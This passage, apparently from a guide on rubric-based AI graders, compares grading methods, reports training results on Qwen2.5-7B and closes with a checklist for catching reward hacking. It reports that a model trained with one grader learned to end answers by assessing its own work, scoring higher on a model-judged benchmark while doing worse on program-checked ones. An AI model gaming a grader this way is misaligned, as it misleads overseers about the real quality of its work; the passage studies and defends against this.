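A better criterion doesn't help if the grader can't tell whether an answer meets it. One request in Liu and Wang's tests was for a college recommendation that used the letter p at least 15 times. One answer had 16 and the other had 13. Their grader, ReVeR, counted the letter with a short program and chose the correct answer in all six runs. Another grader, Rubric-ARM, had nearly the same criterion but could only read the answers, and it chose the wrong one every time, whichever came first.

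ReVeR writes its rubric from the request alone and divides it into hard rules and principles. It marks each hard rule 0 or 1 and each principle from 0 to 100, and it can run Python for anything a program can compute. If an answer meets $h$ hard rules and its average mark on the principles is $m$, its score is

$$h + \frac{m}{101}.$$

The second term is always less than 1, so no amount of polish can make up for one broken rule.

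Liu and Wang then used several graders to train Qwen2.5-7B. Programs check the answers in IFEval and MulDimIF, while a model judges Arena-Hard.

| Grader used in training | IFEval | MulDimIF | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 77.0 | 51.7 | 52.9 |
| Rubric-ARM (reads only) | 73.8 | 39.3 | 62.0 |
| Rubric-RM (reads only) | 80.0 | 51.3 | 56.0 |
| ReVeR, basic version | 81.1 | 58.7 | 52.5 |

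The model trained with Rubric-ARM, the one that so often ended its answers by assessing its own work, looks best on Arena-Hard and worst on both tests that programs check. The results for ReVeR are unusually convincing because two of the three don't depend on a model's opinion. But they don't prove that running code prevents gaming, because Rubric-RM also reads answers without running code, and the model trained with it ended only 17 of its 541 answers with a summary or self-assessment.

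Liu and Wang also found that a grader can get better at predicting preferences while its rubrics get worse. Further training of the rubric writer raised the grader's average accuracy at picking the preferred answer in a pair from 68.1% to 69.1%. But on instruction-following requests, the F1 score for how well the rubrics matched experts' criteria fell from 46.3 to 38.1.

Tools help less when no program can settle the question. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested whether model judges notice faults in the work of research agents. The best scores were 45.7% for reasoning, 54.5% for tool use and 47.5% for final reports. Judges generally detected badly formed tool calls more easily than claims the evidence didn't support. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey comparing five judges that can gather evidence, found uneven gains on preference-based benchmarks.

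Even when a criterion needs judgment, software can reject a verdict that lacks evidence. *AgentStripes* (2026), a method for rating AI agents from their code, counts a quotation only if the text appears in the cited file within three lines of the stated position. The software drops any rating above zero that isn't supported by a verified quotation or a finding from an automatic tool. Wahi's automatic checks on rewritten prompts could also overrule a model's approval. But a genuine quotation can still be irrelevant, and checking quotations added little in *OPD Before RL*.

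### A checklist by stakes

**For a one-off review loop**, with one piece of work and a few drafts:

- Use code for every criterion that code can check, and don't let a model overrule a failure.
- Include criteria for false statements and padding, and make sure an empty answer can't pass.
- Grade each draft in a new session and save every version.
- Have a person compare the first, last and highest-scoring drafts without seeing the scores.

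**For a standing pipeline**, where the same grader checks work every day, add the following:

- Calibrate the grader before launch, and again whenever the model, prompt or rubric changes.
- Store the version of each with every score, and keep a fixed set of tasks for comparison.
- Send about 5% of outputs to a stronger grader from another developer and plot both scores.
- Track length, factual claims and stock phrases.
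- Read ten random outputs and ten of the highest-scoring ones each week, and more if a rare fault would be serious.
- Before changing the generator or its instructions, run a blind comparison of 100 pairs without the rubric.

**For training**, where a shortcut becomes part of the model, add these as well:

- Attack the rubric and repair it before the first run.
- Choose a reference grader that has no part in the training, and use it regularly on new questions with different criteria.
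- Save checkpoints and keep the one with the best reference score, even if the proxy score is still rising.
- Try removing 30% to 50% of the criteria at random, since this costs almost nothing.
- Use vetoes for serious faults, and revise the rubric when people or the reference grader find a new shortcut.
- Before release, have people who haven't seen the rubric compare the trained model's answers with the untrained model's.
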